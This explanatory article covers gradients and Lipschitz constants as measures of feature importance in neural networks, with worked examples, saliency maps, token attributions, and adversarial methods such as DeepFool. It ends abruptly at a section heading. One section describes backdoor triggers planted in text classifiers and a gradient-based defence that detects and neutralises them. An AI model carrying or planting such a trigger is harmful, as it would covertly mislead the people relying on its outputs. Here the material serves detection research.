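# Gradient magnitude and Lipschitz bounds as measures of input feature importance in neural networks

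## What does it mean to say that a network relies on an input feature?

A neural network computes its answer from a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the income and age on a loan application. Each number is a feature, and so is a group of numbers that belong together, such as the vector that represents a word. A trained network can combine thousands of features through millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which features drive a given answer. Attribution methods try to identify them by scoring how much each feature mattered.

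One of the oldest measures of a feature's importance, and one of the quickest to compute, is the size of the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as the feature changes. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the size of that rate. Both are exact mathematical properties of the network, so most disputes are about what "importance" means rather than about the numbers.

### Logits, gradients and Lipschitz constants

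A classifier is a function that takes an input x of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit, and a further formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The logit difference, which is one class's logit minus another's, is enough to compare two classes. It is zero exactly where the two tie. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie.

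Suppose a bank has a model with two features, which it has rescaled so that the average applicant has 0 on both. The logit difference between "will repay" and "will default" is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.

Raise x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ still, and f goes up by 3. That rate is the partial derivative of f with respect to x₁. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is −4. Side by side, the two form the input gradient, (3, −4). The signs give the direction of each effect, and the absolute values, 3 and 4, are the usual importance scores. (For a model with several outputs, the gradients stack up into a table, the Jacobian.)

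The length of this gradient is √(9 + 16) = 5, which is the fastest rate at which f can change for a step in any direction. A step of length one along (0.6, −0.8) raises f by 5, while a step of the same length along (0.8, 0.6) leaves f unchanged. The outputs for any two inputs therefore differ by at most five times the distance between the inputs. This makes 5 the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The constant depends on how we measure distance, and it becomes 3 + 4 = 7 if a "unit step" lets every feature move by up to one at the same time.

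A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient generally changes with the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as a running example. The gradient of this function is (x₂, x₁), so at the point (3, 0) the slope is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, and at (0, 3) these values are swapped. Over the whole plane the slopes grow without limit, so there is no global Lipschitz constant. Over the square in which both features lie between −3 and 3, the gradient's maximum length is √18, about 4.2, which is the local Lipschitz constant for the square. The slope for x₁ alone never exceeds 3 in magnitude there, so 3 is a per-feature bound. Any larger number, such as 10, is also a valid bound, but a looser one.

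### The origin of saliency maps

Sensitivity analysis is the study of a formula through its derivatives, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists applications of it in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues applied it to single classifications. They wanted to know why a classifier had given a particular data point its label, whereas feature selection methods of the time ranked features for a whole data set. They proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point as the explanation.

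The researchers' main test used a Gaussian process classifier, which is not a neural network, to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations in DNA. Each compound was represented by counts of 142 molecular substructures. The model was not told which substructures cause or counteract mutations. The researchers computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their mean gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five that chemists knew to counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138, so their gradients were among the most negative.

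In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to large image networks. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, and then treated a deep network as roughly linear near a given image, with the gradient serving as the weights. They took the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel, kept the largest absolute value across the pixel's colour channels, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that is repeated during training.

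The maps tended to highlight the object in the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues used them to seed a colour segmentation and draw boxes around objects, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to class labels. The result was respectable for a method with no training in locating objects, though the segmentation step contributed to it.

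### One input or the whole data set

The mutation study also shows why one might want a separate score for each input. Epoxides are a substructure that generally makes compounds mutagenic. The gradient was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained one, but slightly negative for almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids. Someone looking only at the average gradient over all compounds would have missed this exception.

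A feature's importance score is local if it describes the model's behaviour on one input, and global if it describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that most global scores are averages of local ones. A feature can still be important over the data set but unimportant for a particular input, or the reverse.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes this precise by defining three senses in which a feature can have no importance. The strongest is that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the input. A weaker condition is that the output is constant in the feature throughout some neighbourhood of the given input. The weakest is that the partial derivative is zero at that input. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. In the product model, x₁ has zero slope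 at (3, 0) but matters almost everywhere else, so a zero on a saliency map is poor evidence that the network ignores a feature in general.

### Influence and informativeness

The input gradient measures a feature's influence, which is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes. Influence differs from informativeness, which is how much the feature tells us about the true label, regardless of how the model uses it. The true label does not appear in the gradient's definition, and Baehrens and colleagues stated explicitly that their explanations concern the label the classifier gives, whether or not it is correct.

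A network can ignore an informative feature or rely on an uninformative one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, the label equals x₁, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ with a little noise. The second feature is highly informative, but a model that outputs x₁ has zero slope for it. In the second example, x₁ and x₂ are identical and unrelated to the label, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂. Its slopes are 1 and −1, although neither feature carries any information about the label. Something similar happens in practice with suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label by themselves but help a model cancel noise in another feature.

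An analyst's task determines whether a feature's score should reflect only what the model uses or also correlations in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They scored the features with two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, because the model didn't use it. The version that keeps the correlations gave it some credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use. The gradient is like the first version in this respect, because the partial derivative for a feature that is not in the model is zero.

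Chen and colleagues argue that a refused loan applicant needs the first kind of score. In a model of loan defaults, resetting an applicant's features to the average in the order given by the first kind lowered the predicted risk much faster than using the order given by the second. A biologist looking for genes cares little about any particular model and so needs the second kind, which respects correlations. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the second kind recovered more of the 40. It seems right to choose the score according to its purpose. Because a large gradient is a fact about the model, using it to support a claim about the world requires further argument.

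### A small change or a removal

The bank's model has slopes of 3 and −4, so by gradient size, x₂ is the more important feature for every applicant. For an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.1, f = 6.6. We can "remove" each feature in turn by setting it to its average, 0.

| Feature | Size of slope | f after setting the feature to 0 | Size of change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

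By this measure x₁ is fifteen times as important as x₂. Both rankings are correct. They differ because the gradient is a rate per unit of change, while removal multiplies that rate by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This applicant is far from average on x₁ and close to average on x₂.

The same gap appears with images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a gradient heatmap for a photograph of a rooster. The heatmap marks the pixels one would change to raise or lower the model's score for "rooster", which is probably not what someone wants to know when they ask why the model classified the photograph as a rooster.

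Removing a feature also poses a problem, because another value must take its place. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product model at the point (1, 1), using a method that averages gradients along the straight line from a reference point to the input. Each feature gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but x₂ gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0).

One can also delete a feature and retrain the model, and by this test a feature with a nonzero slope can have no importance. Raskutti and colleagues consider a model that outputs x₁/2 + x₂/2, where the two features are exact copies of each other. Both slopes are one half, but after either feature is deleted, a retrained model predicts just as well from the other, so each has an importance of zero. Deleting both would ruin the model. Retraining can also change the results on real data, though less sharply. Ewald and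 colleagues trained one model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature and season, and scored the features once by shuffling their values and once by retraining without them. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order.

### What people use the scores for

Engineers use attributions mostly for debugging. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge them helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient alone for explaining a network's internal computation. Scientists use them to rank or select features. In a problem from mathematical physics, *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* (2022) ranks a network's inputs by the average absolute partial derivative of the loss, the quantity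 that training minimises. This score differs slightly from the gradient of the output because the loss also depends on the correct answer, or label.

The highest-stakes use of feature attribution is checking whether a model relies on the wrong cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a network that reads X-rays and might rely on a timestamp in the corner of the image instead of the tissue a doctor would examine. If the attribution map highlights the timestamp, the engineer appears to have caught the problem before any patient is harmed.

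Attribution methods can mark a feature as important even when it was not a clue to the class during training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the class. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to all the networks. None of the five was the plain gradient, although two average gradients. The methods highlighted the watermark in every condition, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image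 accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the marked area received, while the watermark's link to the class during training accounted for at most 3%.

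## Why does the gradient measure a feature's influence?

The gradient is an exact measure of a feature's influence in the limit of small changes, because a partial derivative describes the effect of a change that shrinks towards zero. For larger changes, its accuracy depends on how quickly the slope changes.

### The first-order approximation

Take a model f and an input x, and add a small amount d to feature j while leaving the other features alone. The output changes by about d times the partial derivative:

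f(x with d added to feature j) − f(x) ≈ d · ∂f/∂xⱼ.

The approximation has an error only because the slope changes as feature j moves. Suppose the slope changes by at most M for every unit that feature j moves. After feature j has moved a distance t, the slope differs from its starting value by at most Mt. The error is the sum of these differences from t = 0 to t = d, which is at most the area of a triangle with base d and height Md, or Md²/2.

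For example, the function f(x) = x² has slope 2 at x = 1, and M is 2 everywhere. Based on the slope, a step of 0.1 should raise f by 0.2, but it raises f by 0.21. The error of 0.01 is exactly Md²/2. A step of 1 should raise f by 2 but raises it by 3, so the error is a hundred times as large for a step ten times as long.

*Saliency Learning* (2019) derives the same approximation by writing the network as a Taylor series, a sum of terms in rising powers of the step, and dropping every term above the first power. For a short step, the main dropped term is half the second derivative times the square of the step, and M bounds that second derivative.

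When several features change at once, a change in one can alter the slope for another. The product model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (0, 3) at the point (3, 0). If both features rise by 0.1, the estimated increase from the gradient is 0.3, but the true increase is 3.1 × 0.1 = 0.31. The extra 0.01 comes from the two features changing together. The same error limit applies if d is the length of the whole step and M limits how fast the whole gradient changes.

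The larger M is, the shorter the steps for which the error limit stays small. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares a linear function with a linear function that has fine noise added. For the linear function, M is zero, and its value and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. For the noisy one, the gradient at a point depends on the noise and gives no information about the overall trend. Someone who sees only the gradient can't tell which kind of function it came from. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) always stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Here M is 10,000, so the error limit stays below 0.01 only for steps shorter than about 0.0014.

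Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the approximation is exact within each piece. But the slope can jump where two pieces meet, and no finite M bounds its rate of change there.

### One backward pass for every feature

A small ReLU network shows how a computer gets the derivatives. It has two hidden units and one output:

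- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)
- f = 3h₁ − h₂

At the input (1, 1), the first unit receives 3 and outputs 3. The second receives −2 and outputs 0, so f = 9.

By the chain rule, a partial derivative is a sum over all the paths from the feature to the output (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the units it passes through. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 0 × (−1) = 0, so the derivative for x₁ is 6. The same sum for x₂ gives 3.

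A deep network has too many paths to list. Backpropagation computes the same total by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. In the example, f has slope 3 with respect to h₁ and −1 with respect to h₂. Multiplying these by the units' slopes gives 3 and 0, and multiplying those results by the first layer's weights gives 6 and 3. Each layer reuses the results of the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the derivative of f with respect to every input number.

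The alternative to computing the gradient is to change each feature in turn and run the network again. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and each would need an extra run. Ancona and colleagues note that methods of this kind can take hours for one image.

### The largest effect of a small change

If every feature changes a little, the output changes by about the sum of each feature's slope times its change, which is the dot product of the gradient and the step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it equals that product when they point the same way. The small step of length ε that raises the output most therefore follows the gradient, and it raises the output by about ε times the gradient's length.

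As with the Lipschitz constant, the answer depends on the norm, which is the way we measure the step. For the bank's model, f = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1:

| Limit on the step | Best step | Rise in f |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length at most 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| Each feature moves by at most 1 | (1, −1) | 7 |
| The movements add up to at most 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |

The choice of norm doesn't affect the ranking of single-number features, because moving one feature by ε changes the output by ε times the size of its slope under all three limits. It can reverse the ranking of features that are groups of numbers. Suppose one group has slopes (3, 3, 3, 3) and another has (7, 0, 0, 0). The second group ranks higher by Euclidean length, 7 to 6, but the first ranks higher, 12 to 7, if every number may move by up to one.

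Researchers use different norms to reduce a feature's gradient to a single score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient across a pixel's colour channels, which corresponds to limiting the total change across those channels. For words, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) gives the L2 and L1 norms as the usual choices.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large slope as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about images and trained networks that the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

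### Sign, input value and unit

Taking the absolute value of a slope removes its sign. In the bank example, the slopes are 3 and −4, so x₂ ranks first by absolute value but last by signed slope, because increasing x₂ lowers the score. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods for this reason, since a map of absolute values doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The absolute value is enough if the aim is only to find which features the model is sensitive to.

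A second choice is whether to multiply the gradient by the input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. Setting feature j to zero is a step of −xⱼ, which should lower the output by xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. For the bank's applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.1, the products are 6 and −0.4. These match the effects of removing each feature because the model is linear. They add up to 5.6, the applicant's score of 6.6 minus the model's constant of 1.

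The gradient and the product of gradient and input are useful for different purposes. In Ancona and colleagues' model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the gradient shows that the next pound should go into the second investment, while the product shows that 100,000 already in the first will yield more than 1,000 in the second. They call the gradient a "local" attribution and the product a "global" one, although both describe a single input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and stresses that the two kinds of attribution capture different things and that comparisons should keep them separate.

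In a deep network, setting a feature to zero is rarely a small change, so the error in the gradient's estimate of its effect can be large. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes an image network that gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. The gradient times the input, summed over the whole image, was only 0.000046. As the image's brightness increased, the probability levelled off long before full brightness, so the gradient at the original image was close to zero.

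The product of gradient and input also depends on which value is encoded as zero. A pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its gradient, so if black is encoded as zero, every pixel of a black object on a white background scores zero. Shrikumar and colleagues found that multiplying by the input substantially improved saliency maps. Ancona and colleagues are more cautious, because some of the maps' sharpness may come from the original image.

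The gradient and gradient times input can be seen as measuring how the same network responds to different changes in its input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular attribution methods all fit a simple linear model to the network around the input, and differ in the changes they consider and in how they measure the fit. The plain gradient is the best fit for tiny random changes to all the features. Gradient times input is the best fit when the whole input is multiplied by a factor just below one. Han and colleagues also prove that a linear explanation that fits well for one set of changes must fit badly for some other set, unless the network is linear. So it is hard to say which score is better without first saying which changes matter.

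The gradient also depends on the feature's unit of measurement. Suppose that a model's output rises by 2 for every metre of a person's height. If height is recorded in centimetres instead, the slope is 0.02, a hundred times smaller. Height may then drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although no prediction has changed.

Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this case, since 1.8 × 2 and 180 × 0.02 are both 3.6. It fails when a change of unit also moves the zero point. If the output rises by 1 for every degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C scores 20. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 °F and the slope is 1/1.8, so the score is about 38.

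A common remedy is to measure each feature in standard deviations, so that a slope gives the effect of a typical variation in the data. The ranking of features then depends on the data set used to compute the standard deviations. Differing units are mostly not a problem for pixels, which share one brightness scale, but they are for a table of age, income and blood pressure.

### Scores for words

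A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector called an embedding. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, so a token's score must combine many entries. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, gives two formulas for this. One is the length of the token's gradient, √(Σ gᵢ²), where gᵢ is the slope for eᵢ, the i-th number in the embedding. The other is the absolute value of the dot product of the embedding and the gradient, |Σ eᵢgᵢ|.

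The gradient's length measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding can have. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient times input for a whole token. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) derives it using a variable that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The derivative with respect to this variable is the dot product, which therefore estimates the effect of removing the word.

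The two scores can differ greatly. If a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (4, −2), the dot product is 4 − 4 = 0 and the gradient's length is √20, about 4.5. Removing the token should have almost no effect, but some small changes to its embedding would have a large effect.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) made early use of gradients on word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For "I hate the movie", the derivatives in all three networks were by far the largest at "hate".

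### Jacobian Scopes

A modern language model predicts the next token by computing a final hidden state, the vector y, and converting it into one logit for each token in its vocabulary. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) scores each input token by how far it can move y in a chosen direction.

Let J be the Jacobian of y with respect to one token's embedding, and let v be a unit vector in the direction of interest. A small change δ to the embedding moves y by about Jδ. The part of that movement along v is vᵀJδ, the dot product of vᵀJ with δ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a change of length ε moves y along v by at most about ε times the length of vᵀJ. That length is the token's influence score. For example, if J has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) and v is (0, 1), then vᵀJ is (1, 3). Its length is about 3.2, so a change of length 0.01 moves y along v by at most about 0.032.

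Computing all of J takes one backward pass for every number in y, which can mean thousands of passes. The product vᵀJ takes only one backward pass for all the tokens in the text, because it is the gradient of a single number, v · y. Liu and colleagues timed this pass on one graphics card at 0.027 seconds for an example whose forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

They propose three directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the vector that turns y into the logit of a chosen word. The score is then the ordinary gradient length for that logit.
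- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y without turning it spreads the logits apart, so this score measures how much a token affects the model's confidence.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small shift of y would alter the predicted probabilities most.

In Liu and colleagues' examples, a LLaMA model's prediction of "truthful" traced back mainly to the word "deceive" in its instructions. A prediction that a person was "liberal" traced back to "Columbia", and a prediction of "conservative" traced back to "the South". When the same model continued a chaotic series of numbers, the scores were high for earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. These examples are suggestive, but their plausibility is weak evidence that the marked tokens are the ones that matter.

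The researchers therefore ran a deletion test on six models with roughly one to four billion parameters. They used 1,000 story passages in which the last word is hard to guess without the full context, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. They zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word. A more negative change means the prediction depended more on those tokens. The table shows a typical case and the clearest exception.

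| Method of choosing tokens | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (averaged from an all-zero input) | −1.19 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.20 |

All the gradient methods did far better than chance. Across twelve pairings of model and data set, the best Scope significantly beat the best of the other methods in ten, lost in one and tied in one. The margins were mostly small, and the comparison slightly favors the Scopes because the researchers picked the best of three Scopes against the best of two serious rivals on the same passages. Semantic Scope, which is the plain gradient length, beat gradient times input in six pairings and lost in the other six, so these results seem to give no general reason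 to prefer either method for language models.

Temperature and Fisher Scope did well even though they don't use the correct word and the test measures only that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole prediction are also the ones its likely words depend on. When they repeated the test with a padding token in place of the zeros, a Scope method came first or tied for first in all twelve pairings, including the one the Scope methods had lost with zeros. The ranking of closely matched methods evidently depends on what replaces the deleted tokens.

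### Finding a planted trigger

Attributions are hard to check when nobody knows which words drive the model. Backdoor attacks provide a test case in which the influential word is known in advance. The attacker trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as the rare string "mn", appears in the text, and to behave normally otherwise.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) uses token gradients to find such triggers. For each token, the method takes the length of the gradient of the predicted class's logit and divides it by the sentence average. It multiplies the result by a second score, based on the model's attention weights, for how much more attention the token receives than the average token. If the highest product in a sentence exceeds a threshold set on clean text, the method corrupts the suspicious word by inserting or replacing a character or two and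 runs the model again. In one example, adding "mn" to a news item labelled as sport made the model classify it as world news, and the defence restored the correct label.

With the language model BERT, the success rate of all three standard attacks fell to zero on all three data sets, while accuracy on clean text stayed between 91% and 95%. Results were worse for some other models, and one attack on DeBERTa still succeeded 48.5% of the time. Gradients alone did worse than gradients and attention together in the tests that separated them. The experiment is good evidence that a token with an overwhelming influence tends to have a large gradient, but triggers are extreme cases, and ordinary words share their influence with their neighbours.

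### Can a derivative apply to words?

A sentence can contain "good" or "bad", but not a word 1% of the way from one to the other. The derivative with respect to an embedding therefore describes the model's response to inputs that no text can produce, and one might doubt that it shows anything about the influence of real words.

The derivative exists because the network computes with the numbers in the embedding and would accept any others. The first-order approximation also estimates the effect of swapping one word for another, as the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. But the vocabulary fixes the size of the step, d, and the error bound of Md²/2 may be larger than the estimate. Only a test on real words can show whether the estimate is accurate.

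The gradient seems to predict the effect of large input changes fairly well. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that the dot-product score selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search that left out each word in turn. The search needs one run of the network per word, while the gradient needs a single forward and backward pass. The deletion tests by Liu and colleagues, which also make a large change by zeroing out a token, support the same conclusion.

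A low gradient score is less reliable than a high one. Li and colleagues gave their simplest network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The derivatives were large for "though the plot is interesting" and negligible for "I hate the movie", but the network correctly rated the sentence as very negative. Given only the second clause, it confidently gave a positive rating, so it must have relied on the first clause to rate the full sentence. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may fail when the network is highly nonlinear.

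## When does the gradient point straight at the decision boundary?

A classifier's answer changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary. In a linear model, the gradient of the logit difference at every input lies along the shortest route to the boundary. In a neural network, this is certain only on the boundary. Further away, whether it holds depends on how much the gradient changes direction between the input and the boundary.

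### The gradient on the boundary

Let g be the logit difference between two classes, so g is zero everywhere on the boundary between them. At a point p on the boundary, the rate of change of g is then zero in every direction tangent to the boundary. This rate is the dot product of the gradient of g and the direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to all of these directions. If the gradient at p is not zero, it is therefore a normal vector of the boundary.

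A zero gradient does not show which direction is normal to the boundary. For example, g = x₁³ is zero along the line x₁ = 0, which has the normal (1, 0), but the gradient there is (0, 0). The argument also requires g to have a gradient at p, and a ReLU network may not have one where two of its linear pieces meet.

The gradient of a single logit is generally not normal to the decision boundary. Suppose class A has the logit 3x₁ and class B has the logit 10 − 4x₂. The difference is g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and its gradient, (3, 4), is normal to the boundary. The gradient of A's logit alone is (3, 0), which gives x₂ no importance even though x₂ affects which class the model predicts.

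Away from the boundary, the same argument shows that the gradient is normal to the contour on which g keeps its current value, but that contour may not be parallel to the boundary.

### The distance to a flat boundary

At the point (4, 2), g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 equals 10. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so g can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, and the boundary g = 0 must be at least 10/5 = 2 away. The unit normal is the gradient divided by its length, (0.6, 0.8), and moving a distance of 2 in the opposite direction reaches the boundary at (2.8, 0.4).

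On the shortest route to the boundary, each feature moves by the distance to the boundary times the size of its component in the unit normal. Here x₁ moves by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and x₂ by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A feature moving alone would have to move by the distance divided by the size of its component, which is 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3 for x₁ and 2/0.8 = 2.5 for x₂. If a component is zero, the boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis, and changing that feature alone cannot alter the answer.

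The normal's components are the slopes divided by a common number, so they rank the features exactly as the gradient does. Unlike the gradient, the distance to the boundary measures how close the input is to a different answer. The exact distance is intractable for a deep network, so *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) estimates it with the linear formula, the logit difference divided by the length of its gradient.

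### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, repeat the linear calculation to find a small change that alters a network's answer. Their method treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where that linear model puts the boundary, and computes a new gradient there. It stops when the answer changes. Each step is

x ← x − g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²,

where ∇g is the gradient and ‖∇g‖ is its length.

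The decision boundary of g = x₁x₂ − 1 is a curve. At the starting point (3, 1), g = 2 and the gradient is (1, 3), so DeepFool's first step leads to (2.8, 0.4), where g = 0.12. The second step leads to (2.794, 0.358), where g = 0.00025. The total distance moved is 0.674. The nearest boundary point is (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662, so DeepFool slightly overestimates the distance. The gradient also changes direction, with the slope in x₂ rising from three times the slope in x₁ at the start to 8.5 times at the nearest boundary point.

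With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the logit difference by the length of its gradient, then steps toward the nearest boundary. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. If a class trails the predicted class by 1 and the gradient of the difference has length 0.5, its boundary is an estimated 2 away. If another class trails by 3 and the gradient has length 6, its boundary is an estimated 0.5 away.

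On the image network GoogLeNet, the changes DeepFool found had an average length of 0.19% of the image's length as a vector. Those found by the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient, averaged 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because a sign step is suited to limiting the change in each pixel rather than the total length. Still, the gap suggests that a single gradient is often a poor guide to the nearest boundary.

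DeepFool often misses the nearest point on the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that nothing in the method keeps it close to the original input. The shortest route must meet the boundary at a right angle, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested whether DeepFool's route does in *SuperDeepFool* (2023). On CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs, they measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's total step and the gradient at its endpoint, which is 1 when the two are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger ones.

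Their remedy adds a correction after DeepFool has crossed the boundary. It keeps only the part of the total step that lies along the new gradient, then repeats if the network has returned to its original answer. In the curved example, one correction moves the endpoint to (2.916, 0.342), very close to the true nearest point. The cosines for the two larger networks rose to 0.72 and 0.80. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median distance fell from 0.31 to 0.09, so DeepFool had overestimated it more than threefold.

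### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one. All the inputs in a region turn on the same units. Any decision boundary that crosses a region is flat there, and the region's constant gradient is perpendicular to that boundary.

The trouble is that the boundary implied by a region's linear formula may lie outside the region, where the formula no longer applies. Consider a network with two hidden units and a direct link from x₁ to the output:

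- h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 2)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1)
- g = x₁ + 3 + 2h₁ − 4h₂

At (0, 0) both units are off, so g = x₁ + 3 and the gradient is (1, 0). If this formula held everywhere, the boundary would be at x₁ = −3, whatever x₂ is. But h₁ turns on at x₁ = −2, and g then rises as x₁ falls further. At (−3, 0), g is 2 instead of 0, and there is no boundary where x₂ is below 1.

The real boundary lies where h₂ is on. Its nearest point is about (−0.41, 1.65), at a distance of 1.7, and the gradient there is (1, −4). A saliency map at (0, 0) gives x₂ a score of zero, although x₂ has four times the slope of x₁ at the nearest boundary. DeepFool also fails here, because it jumps to (−3, 0) and then alternates between (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) forever.

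Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe this failure as a gradient that is normal to the extension of a boundary segment rather than to a real segment. They infer that the failure is common because attacks with many gradient steps usually beat attacks with one. It is also easy to detect for a single input. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) describes an algorithm that projects the input onto the implied boundary and runs the network on the result. If the class is unchanged and the point isn't on a real boundary, the projection has landed outside the region.

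Two networks can make identical decisions but differ in whether their gradients point at the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for essentially any two-class classifier, some function makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. This function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its gradient lies along the line to the nearest boundary point, except where two or more points are equally near and the gradient is undefined. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) designed a network that approximates such a function, but ordinary training is not designed to produce one.

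### How far the gradient can differ from the normal

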